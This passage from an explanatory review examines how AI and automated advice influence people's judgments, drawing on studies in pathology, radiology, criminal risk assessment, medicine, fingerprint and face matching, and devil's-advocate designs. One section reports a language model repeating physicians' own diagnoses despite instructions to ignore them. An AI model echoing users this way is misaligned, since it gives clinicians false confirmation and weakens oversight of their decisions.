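But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimating tumour cells by eye is imprecise, and a pathologist who said 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without the AI, so it can't show how many judgments would have crossed the threshold anyway.

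The same problem affects the weight of advice. The researchers used a version of the measure that ignores the direction in which people moved:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Suppose a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and two weeks later she ignores the AI and says 30%. The ordinary weight of advice is (30 − 40) / (60 − 40) = −0.5, which is negative because she moved away from the advice. The normalised weight is 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, which looks like moderate agreement with the AI. A group that ignored the AI completely would therefore score above 0, and the reported mean of 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence.

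A second analysis, which did account for direction, gave a similar result. For a given first estimate, final estimates were about 4.4 points higher when the AI's estimate was 10 points higher. This figure may also be too high, because a second careful look at an image tends to bring a poor estimate closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI's estimate.

The researchers then separated cases where the AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate from cases where it was further away. The AI's weight in this analysis was 0.74 in the first group and 0.30 in the second, so participants apparently resisted much of the bad advice but not all of it. Part of the difference may again come from participants taking a second look, since the first group includes many poor first estimates that would have improved without help.

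More experienced participants relied on the AI less. So did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, although this link was of borderline significance. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in her final answer is a poor sign that she has resisted the model's influence.

None of this shows whether it is better to judge first, because everyone in the experiment made an unaided estimate before seeing the AI's. The two-week gap also makes the experiment unlike an ordinary judge-first workflow, where a reviewer would have her first answer in front of her and might feel committed to it.

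### Time pressure

The countdown raised the mean weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. The researchers interpret this as stronger anchoring under time pressure. But the countdown also made unaided estimates less accurate without affecting the AI, so participants had good reason to give the AI's advice more weight. Their average error with the AI rose by only half a point under the countdown.

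The countdown also did not make participants abandon correct judgments more often. When they did abandon one, their errors were larger with the countdown than without it, which the researchers interpret as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But there were only 19 such cases in each condition, and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

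Rastogi and colleagues had earlier tested the opposite approach, giving people more time. According to Collins, they asked online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen. In the first experiment, workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and the researchers reversed the AI's prediction in 8 of the 36 cases. Workers with 25 seconds rejected these reversed predictions more often than those with less time, but the effect was barely significant.

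The second experiment tested giving workers more time where it was expected to help most. Some workers had 18 seconds for every student. Others had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and some of these also saw whether it was low or high. Another group worked without the AI.

Workers without the AI were more accurate than every group that had it when the AI was wrong, but much less accurate when it was right. These effects roughly cancelled out because the AI was about as accurate as the workers. Shifting time to the doubtful cases needn't lengthen the working day, but it didn't improve predictions in this experiment. It also differs from judging first, because workers given the extra time have already seen the AI's answer.

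### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which provides pet healthcare, to report which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the assessment and could revise their diagnosis.

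The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a separate panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it. They also selected the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where this standard is most reliable, and split the results for those findings by whether the AI was right.

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
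| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who judged first were 4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and 2 points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. For every 1,000 findings at that error rate, judging first would produce about two or three more correct answers where the AI was wrong and about 19 fewer where it was right. However, the differences in the table could be due to chance, and groups of 11 and 8 people were too small to rule that out.

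There is stronger evidence that the AI influenced radiologists who saw its output immediately. The software put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60% likely. A finding at 59% is hardly different from one at 61%, so a sharp rise in reporting at 60% suggests that the triangle itself had an effect. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below 60% and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%.

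Fogliato and colleagues estimated the jump in reporting at 24 percentage points when participants saw the AI's output immediately and 11 points when they judged the case first, a significant difference. They adjusted for the general rise in reporting with the AI's confidence. The influence was concentrated in less serious findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, which would need immediate care, the two groups reported it about equally often.

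Judging first protected the radiologists mainly because they then largely ignored the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, which the researchers estimated was about 5% of the cases where a radiologist's first diagnosis conflicted with the AI's. Ignoring the AI this often was hard to justify, because it was usually right in those conflicts. The judge-first group's final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings and were 4 percentage points less accurate overall than the AI's. When two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one is correct, so these figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements.

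The researchers suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, like returning to a task after an interruption. They also cite evidence that people regret a reversed decision more, even when the reversal improved the result. A reviewer who must write down an answer first has a position to defend, and this drawback may be unavoidable if the answer is to be independent.

Radiologists who judged first were also less likely to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion, another possible safeguard, when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged. They wanted one 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's answer immediately. For critical findings, the rates were 9% and 22%. Seeing the disagreement early may have made people more willing to doubt themselves, though these rates varied a great deal from person to person.

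Judge-first order didn't measurably slow the radiologists down, and both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. But the judge-first group rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. Radiologists at a hospital that introduced judge-first order might therefore complain about lost time even if the hospital's records showed no delay. The judge-first group also called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, although that difference was not statistically significant.

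### Verdicts before and after an AI's assessment

In many public services, officials see a model's assessment before they record their own. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend, and officials then confirm or modify its rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Officials should agree with most ratings if most are right, so that figure alone doesn't show overreliance. But nobody can tell from a confirmation alone whether the official formed an independent judgment.

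The researchers imitated this procedure with 150 members of the Spanish public. Each participant read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the answer that the statements supported in the first two cases and the opposite answer in the third. One group saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or modified it, then gave a judgment after the assessment was removed from the screen. The other group gave its own judgment first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or modified it.

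| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgments correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
| Correct after confirming or modifying a wrong assessment | 43% | 34% |

The first two rows compare people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment with people who had. Seeing it strongly influenced judgments in both directions, with a loss of 29 percentage points when the AI was wrong and a gain of 28 when it was right. The AI was right in two cases out of three, so over many such cases its assessment might well have helped people.

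The last row is a better guide to what judging first achieves, because it includes what people did after they saw the AI's assessment. Their accuracy fell from 66% before they saw it to 43% after, and their remaining advantage over the AI-first group was not statistically significant.

Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first adopted the AI's wrong assessment, as did 15 of the 76 who saw the AI's assessment first. Most of the others who ended up wrong chose "medium", which the researchers counted as incorrect because the statements pointed clearly one way. Measuring only how often people confirm the AI's answer would miss these "medium" responses.

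A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, used nine cases, clearer statements and a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements suggested innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had not yet seen its assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who had. The wrong assessment had some influence even with easy cases, though both averages were still well on the side of innocence.

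Other experiments with members of the public have also had mixed results on whether judging first helps. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. The most accurate group made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal, and report that a similar earlier experiment of their own found no difference between judging first and seeing the algorithm's prediction first.

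### Physicians and a language model

In the most direct recent test with a language model, letting the AI go first worked slightly better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*) gave 70 American physicians an hour to complete up to six written cases based on real patients. The physicians listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

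One group gave the case to a customised version of GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary medical references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. In both groups, the AI could also compare its analysis with the participant's, comment on each diagnosis and discuss the case further.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
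|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% | |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Physicians did significantly better with the AI than with ordinary references, whether they judged the case before or after seeing its answer. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher than those who judged first, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from about 2 points lower to 8 points higher). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

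Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and the result for that part of the score needs to be replicated. They assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one order or the other, which left 43 people in one group and 27 in the other. The AI-first group never answered a case alone, so nobody knows whether its members were better diagnosticians to begin with than those in the other group.

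The other group did answer alone first, so the trial can show how the AI changed that group's decisions. After physicians saw the AI's analysis, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The increases were also larger, totaling 102 points compared with 13 for the decreases. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians revised readily, and mostly for the better. They had to state whether they were keeping or changing their answers, and they received comments on their reasoning, whereas the radiologists mainly saw flags and confidence scores. Either difference might explain why the physicians were less attached to their first answers.

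Another reason the rate of harm was low is that the AI was usually right. The researchers did not plant mistakes in its answers, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when a model is badly wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, even when it came with visual explanations. A trial that tested both orders with similarly biased advice would show how much harm judging first prevents.

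Judging first probably took a little longer. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but six physicians in the judge-first group had failed to follow the procedure in every case, for instance by leaving out their own answers. Without those six, the difference was significant at 92 seconds, or about two and a half hours over 100 cases. However, the researchers made this comparison after the trial, and people who follow instructions may also be slower for other reasons.

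### When the model sees the physician's answer

Having physicians judge first created a problem in this trial that could not have arisen in the earlier experiments, where the AI outputs were fixed. The language model received the physician's answers along with the case, and they seem to have influenced its analysis even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of judge-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports in its title that such influence can lead to good or bad recommendations.

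A model that repeats the physician's diagnosis is a poor check on it. Worse, the physician may treat the agreement as confirmation and become more confident in a wrong diagnosis. This is a form of circular reporting, with the physician as the original source.

It also makes the trial harder to interpret. If physicians who judged first did slightly worse, the trial can't show whether they clung to their first answers or received less useful advice because the AI had already seen those answers.

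A hospital could avoid the problem by giving the model only the case and hiding its output until the physician has answered. The software could then compare the two answers. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but it would add no work for the physician and keep both first judgments independent.

The trial ran in December 2024 and January 2025, and newer models may be right more often than the one it used. With a more accurate model, physicians who needlessly refuse to revise their first answers would lose more accuracy over many cases. But a physician who has seen the model succeed a hundred times in a row may also have trouble noticing its next mistake unless she has already written down a different answer.

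## Fingerprint and face examiners with ranked candidate lists

A physician can diagnose a patient before she opens the AI's answer, but a fingerprint examiner who searches a police database cannot decide which print matches before she sees the system's results. The database may hold millions of prints, and she compares only the few that the system selects. They arrive as a list, so she knows which print the system ranked most similar before she has compared any of them.

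*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) works. An examiner, the software or both identify features in the mark from the crime scene, such as points where a ridge ends or splits. The system maps how these features lie relative to one another, searches the database for similar maps, and returns the closest prints, ranked by similarity score. The examiner then typically compares the top 10 to 20 candidates with the mark and decides whether any match. Face recognition systems produce similar lists from images such as those from security cameras.

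A high rank is evidence of a match, because a good system usually puts the right person first if that person is in the database. But every list has a top candidate, even when the person who left the mark is not in the database. Large databases also contain more lookalikes. Suppose one person in a million has a print so similar to the mark that a particular examiner would wrongly match them. If she compares the mark with one innocent suspect, her chance of making that mistake is one in a million. A search of 30 million people would find about 30 lookalikes and rank them near the top. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, give the example of the Madrid bombing investigation, where examiners wrongly identified a man whose print was remarkably similar to the one from the scene. The system had found his print in a search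 of tens of millions.

The order of the candidates can also influence an examiner more than it should. Dror and Wertheim cite research in which people favoured the first of several options even when the order was random. An examiner who expects the match to be at the top may look less carefully at the rest of the list.

### Moving the match within the list

Dror and Wertheim tested this on 23 working fingerprint examiners, who thought they were doing ordinary casework. For each of 160 marks of medium or low quality, the researchers prepared five versions of the candidate list. One version left out the matching print. The others had it at the top, in second or third place, lower down (eighth of 10 or fifteenth of 20), or last. Different examiners received different versions at random. They had to judge every print on the list, even after finding a match, which produced 55,200 comparisons.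 In 1,832 of these, the print really matched.

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, later published this research in a journal. The 2011 report gives the errors by position, counting a match as missed if the examiner excluded it or called it inconclusive:

| Position of the matching print | Matches missed |
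|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

These differences were not statistically significant. The published percentages imply that examiners missed 28.6% of matches placed anywhere below the top of the candidate list, 2.4 percentage points more than at the top. If we treat each comparison as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 2 points fewer misses below the top to 6 or 7 points more.

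Examiners spent significantly more time on the matching print when it was at the top of the list, and they were more likely to miss the match when they compared prints quickly. Among quick comparisons, they missed it more often when it was below the top. Dror and Wertheim conclude that ranking leads examiners to spend less time on lower candidates and therefore to miss more matches.

The evidence for that last step is weaker. The researchers assigned the list positions at random, but the examiners chose how long to look, and they may have dismissed some prints quickly for reasons that also made a mistake more likely. The report's coefficients also imply that among slow comparisons, examiners missed the match more often when it was at the top of the list, which would help explain why the totals hardly differ.

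Examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly near the top of the list. In 37 of them, the examiner had declared more than one match in the same list, which suggests a wrong click. The remaining 12 were also concentrated near the top. But the highest-ranked non-matching prints were the ones the system scored as most similar to the mark, so examiners might have mistaken them for matches anywhere on the list.

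Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because some false identifications occurred in lists that also contained the true match. Their argument isn't decisive, because examiners judged each print separately and could mistake a lookalike for the match, then miss the real one. All four such false identifications in the 20-candidate lists were also among the possible wrong clicks.

### Labels on pairs of faces

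Face recognition software can also give a verdict on a single pair of photographs, for instance when a border officer checks a traveller against a passport. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested how such verdicts influence people. The researchers recruited 376 volunteers and analysed answers from 343, who rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and were told either that a computer had made the decision or that a human had. For each pair, some of these volunteers saw one label and others saw the opposite one, so the labels carried no information.

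| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

The labels changed people's decision threshold, much as AI recommendations did in Benk and Miller's experiment on word puzzles. With a "same person" label, volunteers needed less resemblance to declare a match. Their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones did not clearly change, although the estimate of that ability was slightly lower with that label.

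Labels from humans and computers had almost the same effect, even though 18% of volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces and only 8% said they distrusted a computer's. Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step in the middle of the scale, but the average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step. In a follow-up, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that labels had more influence when the faces wore masks, which make them harder to compare.

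People did not know that the labels were worthless, so some movement towards them was reasonable. A real system would usually deserve more trust. In the experiments in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the labels came from a real face recognition system and made people more accurate than they were without help. People also relied on automation more when they had less time. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* also reports a bias, along with a benefit in spotting mismatches when these are rare, as impostors are at a border. But it describes the performance of people and algorithms together as far from ideal, because people do not reliably both correct the algorithm's errors and defer to it when they are wrong themselves.

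### Candidate lists in a 2025 experiment

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) simulated a police search more closely. They showed 149 American adults a security camera image of a robber and three candidates that face recognition software had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the robber. They randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the three candidates.

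Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as most similar to the robber, at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores had no detectable effect on whom they identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score and 33.6% the one with the lowest. The scores may still have had an effect too small to detect in a group of 110.

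Stewart and Kukucka attribute the difference in ratings to the scores. However, they write that the first candidate always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, and that only the order of the faces was random. If so, the experiment can't separate the influence of the score from that of being first.

Personal information had a clearer effect on whom people chose. In another task, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes before, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the military. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the one with similar past crimes, about twice as many as chose either of the others. Some face recognition systems display such details beside each candidate. The faces were all Black in this task and all white in the scores task, so the results don't show that personal information generally influences people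 more than scores do.

The participants were not examiners, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on an attention check. But many people who use face recognition at work have no training either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that only 5% of FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training.

Natural talent may not protect people either. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) had 195 people watch videos resembling security footage and judge whether a face shown afterwards was the same person. When the face did match, being told so made them more accurate, more confident and faster. This effect did not depend on their skill at recognising faces, but only one participant was skilled enough to count as a "super-recogniser", so the study provides little evidence about the specialists some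 police forces employ.

None of these 2025 experiments used output from a current face recognition system. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given working examiners ranked lists from such a system and varied the order of the candidates.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a structured technique for controlling when an examiner sees potentially biasing information. It began with a 2008 letter on DNA analysis, *Sequential Unmasking*, and Dror, Thompson and colleagues developed it in 2015 into linear sequential unmasking. For a fingerprint search, it could work like this:

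1. A case manager removes information the examiner does not need, such as the suspect's criminal record. She still learns what surface the mark came from, because that affects how it looks.
2. She studies the mark alone and writes down its features before she sees any candidate.
3. She compares the mark with the candidates and records her conclusion. If she now wants to change her description of the mark, she adds the change and leaves the original in place.
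4. She receives any other relevant information in a set order, based on how objective and relevant it is, and records any change of mind after each item.

The second step prevents the examiner from working backwards from the candidate. Suppose she finds nine features in a smudged mark, then sees a candidate with twelve in the same area. She looks again and decides that three of the smudges are features. She may be right, since a candidate can draw attention to real detail. But the record shows that she found those three only after seeing the candidate, so a colleague can decide how much weight to give them.

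Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version in 2021 that applies the same principles to other kinds of decisions. Under it, examiners should avoid irrelevant information. If information is relevant but could bias them, they should see as little of it as possible, as late as possible, and record its effect. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this approach for face recognition, along with a check by a second examiner who does not know the first one's conclusion. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model*, recommend it for psychiatric and psychological assessments in court cases. They do not test it, and they cite a review that found few studies describing effective ways to reduce bias in that field.

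Nobody appears to have tested the full procedure on examiners with machine-ranked lists. The closest evidence is from veterinary radiology, where radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less influenced by its flags but also ignored much of its good advice. Examiners using linear sequential unmasking commit themselves less, because at the second step they have only described the mark and have no verdict to defend.

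### Remedies for the list itself

An examiner who has described the mark first still sees the candidates in ranked order. Stewart and Kukucka therefore recommend hiding the scores, shuffling the candidates and adding people known to be innocent, but their experiment tested none of these changes. Gibb and Riemen, who propose the Dutch police system as a benchmark, suggest considering the removal of scores and shuffling of the list only after more research.

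Dror and Wertheim ran two further experiments that bear on scores and order. In both, they varied the spread of the scores so that high scores stood out more in some lists than in others. This alone made no significant difference to how many matches examiners missed. In the later experiment, examiners tended to spend longer on candidates with higher scores. But all the lists displayed scores, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a laboratory hid them.

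In some lists, the researchers also assigned the prints to ranks and scores at random. In the second experiment, examiners missed significantly more matches in these lists. If the two kinds of list were equally common, the reported effect corresponds to a rise in the miss rate from about 21% to 28%. In the third experiment, the random assignment made no significant difference.

This was not a fair test of shuffling as a remedy, because the examiners had no reason to doubt the ranking and the matching prints in the second experiment's reordered lists had about half their usual scores. The increase in missed matches suggests that a false ranking can mislead examiners. If a laboratory hid the scores and told examiners that the order was random, there would be no ranking to mislead them.

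Adding known non-matches to a candidate list helps a laboratory detect false identifications. They work like the volunteers in a police line-up, where a witness who picks one has made an obvious mistake. Without them, nothing about an examiner's wrong choice reveals the error. Suppose a list has ten candidates, none of whom is the culprit, and the laboratory adds ten similar faces of people who died before the crime. If an examiner who makes a false identification is equally likely to choose any of the 20, half of these mistakes will fall on the people who had died. The laboratory would discover those mistakes and could use them to estimate how many others it had missed.

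The added faces must resemble the culprit about as closely as the other candidates do, or examiners will dismiss them too easily. Adding them also doubles the number of comparisons in this example. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2018 paper by Quigley-McBride and Wells whose title says that such fillers can help control for contextual bias in forensic comparisons. This gives the idea some support, but the paper concerns bias from case information, and nobody appears to have tested fillers against the influence of a machine's ranking.

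### What shuffling would discard

The main objection to shuffling is that it hides useful information. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that if a system ranks candidates accurately, examiners may save time by concentrating on the top ones. They argue that researchers need to find out whether the ranking helps examiners more than it biases them before anyone removes it. The objection has become stronger as the systems have improved. Tom, Knorr and Davis (2022) note in *Next Generation Identification system*, a study of the FBI's search system, that fingerprint algorithms have become more sensitive and specific.

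Shuffling adds comparisons only if the laboratory lets examiners stop once they find a match. Suppose the match is on a list of 20, and the system puts it first 90% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to put it in any other place. An examiner who works down the ranked list will reach the match after two comparisons on average, but she will need 10.5 if the list is shuffled. An examiner who must compare every candidate, as those in Dror and Wertheim's study had to, makes 20 comparisons either way.

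Shuffling could also raise or lower accuracy. Examiners in that study spent the most time on the top candidate. With a shuffled list, they might examine every candidate that closely, which would take longer but could catch more matches. Or they might examine every candidate as briefly as they did the lower-ranked ones, and miss matches that the system would have ranked first.

Supporters of hiding the ranking reply that an examiner's opinion is useful to a court because it is separate from the machine's. If the score has already influenced her, a jury that hears both the score and her opinion will count some of the same evidence twice. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by Thompson in which irrelevant information that lowers examiners' decision thresholds can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. But a similarity score is relevant to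 the comparison in a way that a suspect's criminal record isn't, so his result doesn't show that hiding scores would make verdicts more accurate.

A laboratory could use judge-first order to keep the information, showing the examiner the ranks and scores only after she has judged the shuffled candidates. Alternatively, it could withhold them from her entirely and have someone else combine her judgment with the system's. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining independent judgments from examiners and algorithms improved accuracy.

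Even then, the two judgments would not be fully independent. The system chose the candidates because they resemble the mark or the face, and the same resemblance may fool the examiner. Howard and colleagues argue that the same facial features may mislead both people and algorithms, and they suggest developing algorithms whose mistakes are easier for people to notice.

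## Red teams, devil's advocates and opposing arguments

People might notice more of a model's mistakes if someone argued against its output. Suppose a model has flagged the fraud analyst's supplier. A devil's advocate is a person or program assigned to argue against the favoured conclusion, which here means defending the supplier even if it seems guilty. A sincere dissenter would defend the supplier only if they believed it was innocent. A red team is usually a separate group that attacks a plan or assessment, often by thinking like an opponent. It might work out how a dishonest supplier who understood the model could avoid being flagged. AI companies also use "red teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave before its release, which tests the model but not the people who rely on it.

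### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that a devil's advocate also improved group performance compared with expert-based approaches without conflict. Those approaches are similar to giving a group a model's recommendation with no argument against it.

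They report the same benefit for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two techniques in 25 groups that had to plan a complex task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

A devil's advocate may still be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In an early comparison of the two, the devil's advocate seemed to make people think of more support for the view they already held. That experiment didn't specify what the devil's advocate really believed, so Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied it. Some groups knew the devil's advocate agreed with the position she had to argue, some knew she disagreed, and some didn't know. Sincere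 dissent worked better than any of the three kinds of role-play, as measured by the number and quality of solutions people came up with.

These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, since a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition but worse than a real opponent. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a person who truly believes something different stimulates your thinking. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) adds that people turn to role-play because they want this stimulation without the conflict and dislike that come with dissent.

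Sincere dissent also deserves more weight than a devil's advocate's objection because it is statistical evidence of a mistake. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and a colleague objects to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Her objection is six times as likely when the model is wrong, so it raises the probability of a mistake from 20% to 60% before she gives any reasons. A devil's advocate objects every time, so the objection alone leaves the probability at 20%, and only the content of the argument can justify a change of mind.

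### A language model as devil's advocate

People who play devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly or worry about their standing in the group. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the role to a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They hoped it would present genuine opposing views, but it was still an assigned critic because they had instructed it to object.

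In their experiment, 350 people formed 120 groups, usually of three, and predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first made a prediction alone. The group then saw an AI's prediction and discussed the case, and the majority's final answer became the group's decision.

The researchers had deliberately trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences. In the experiment, the AI was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. Participants had little chance to discover this weakness, because the practice cases included nobody from the missing group and the AI got 75% of those cases right.

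The devil's advocate ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and came in four versions. Two argued against the AI's prediction, and two argued against the answer most of the group had first given. In each pair, one version posted three short criticisms at the start, while the other joined the discussion and challenged anyone who argued for the position it opposed. Other groups had no devil's advocate.

Whether a program challenges the majority or the AI matters only when the two disagree. Challenging the majority then means arguing for the AI's answer, which could help a group that stubbornly ignores good advice but would do little to reduce overreliance.

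Only the interactive version that challenged the AI made groups significantly more accurate than those without a devil's advocate (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points, since the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong answer can't exceed 50 points. The evidence is also weak, because the researchers compared four versions with the control groups, and the result would no longer be significant after correcting for those comparisons.

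It is also unclear whether the program reduced overreliance. No version significantly changed how often groups followed the AI's wrong predictions, and the gain in accuracy came mainly from defendants like those in the AI's training data. The version that began with three criticisms of the AI seemed, if anything, to make groups follow the AI's correct predictions more often (p = 0.062). Perhaps unconvincing criticism strengthened people's confidence in the AI, much as role-play had strengthened their first opinions in the earlier research, but the experiment didn't test this.

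One group was asked, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" The AI, called RiskComp, was biased, but the devil's advocate had no information about its training data and the group had no way to check. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the devil's advocate such information in future.

People in the groups with the most accurate version rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' information less useful than people without a devil's advocate did. The researchers suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. Some participants complained that the program repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had.

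Later designs address some of these problems. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) points out that conversational programs can't fully follow a live group discussion, so it is hard for them to choose the right moment to object. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the devil's advocate is instructed to name a rival to the group's preferred job applicant and argue for that person in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts. Arguing for a named alternative is closer to dialectical inquiry and gives the group a specific claim to check.

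A program could also support a sincere dissenter instead of imitating one. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) considers two ways to help a member who disagrees with a more powerful majority. When the program generated its own counterarguments, it broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere, though a better atmosphere doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Participants often felt less safe and less satisfied when the program paraphrased the dissenter's messages to hide who had written them.

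### Reasons for and against a claim

A reviewer working alone could read a case for each possible answer, which goes further than the systems that list options without arguing for them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this approach with 80 people, who each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements meant to fool others.

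Some participants read ChatGPT's verdict on a claim, with an explanation. Others read two explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Reasons for and against | 73% | 56% |
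| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with the ordinary explanation, arguments for both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when the model's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. Both differences were statistically significant. At these rates, arguments for both sides improve overall accuracy only if the model is wrong about more than 40% of claims. This model was wrong about 22%, so for every 100 claims people would gain about five correct answers and lose about eleven.

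People who read both arguments were also no more accurate than those who read the Wikipedia passages. People spent 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with ChatGPT's ordinary explanation. Those given both the passages and the explanation took even longer and were not significantly more accurate than those given only the passages.

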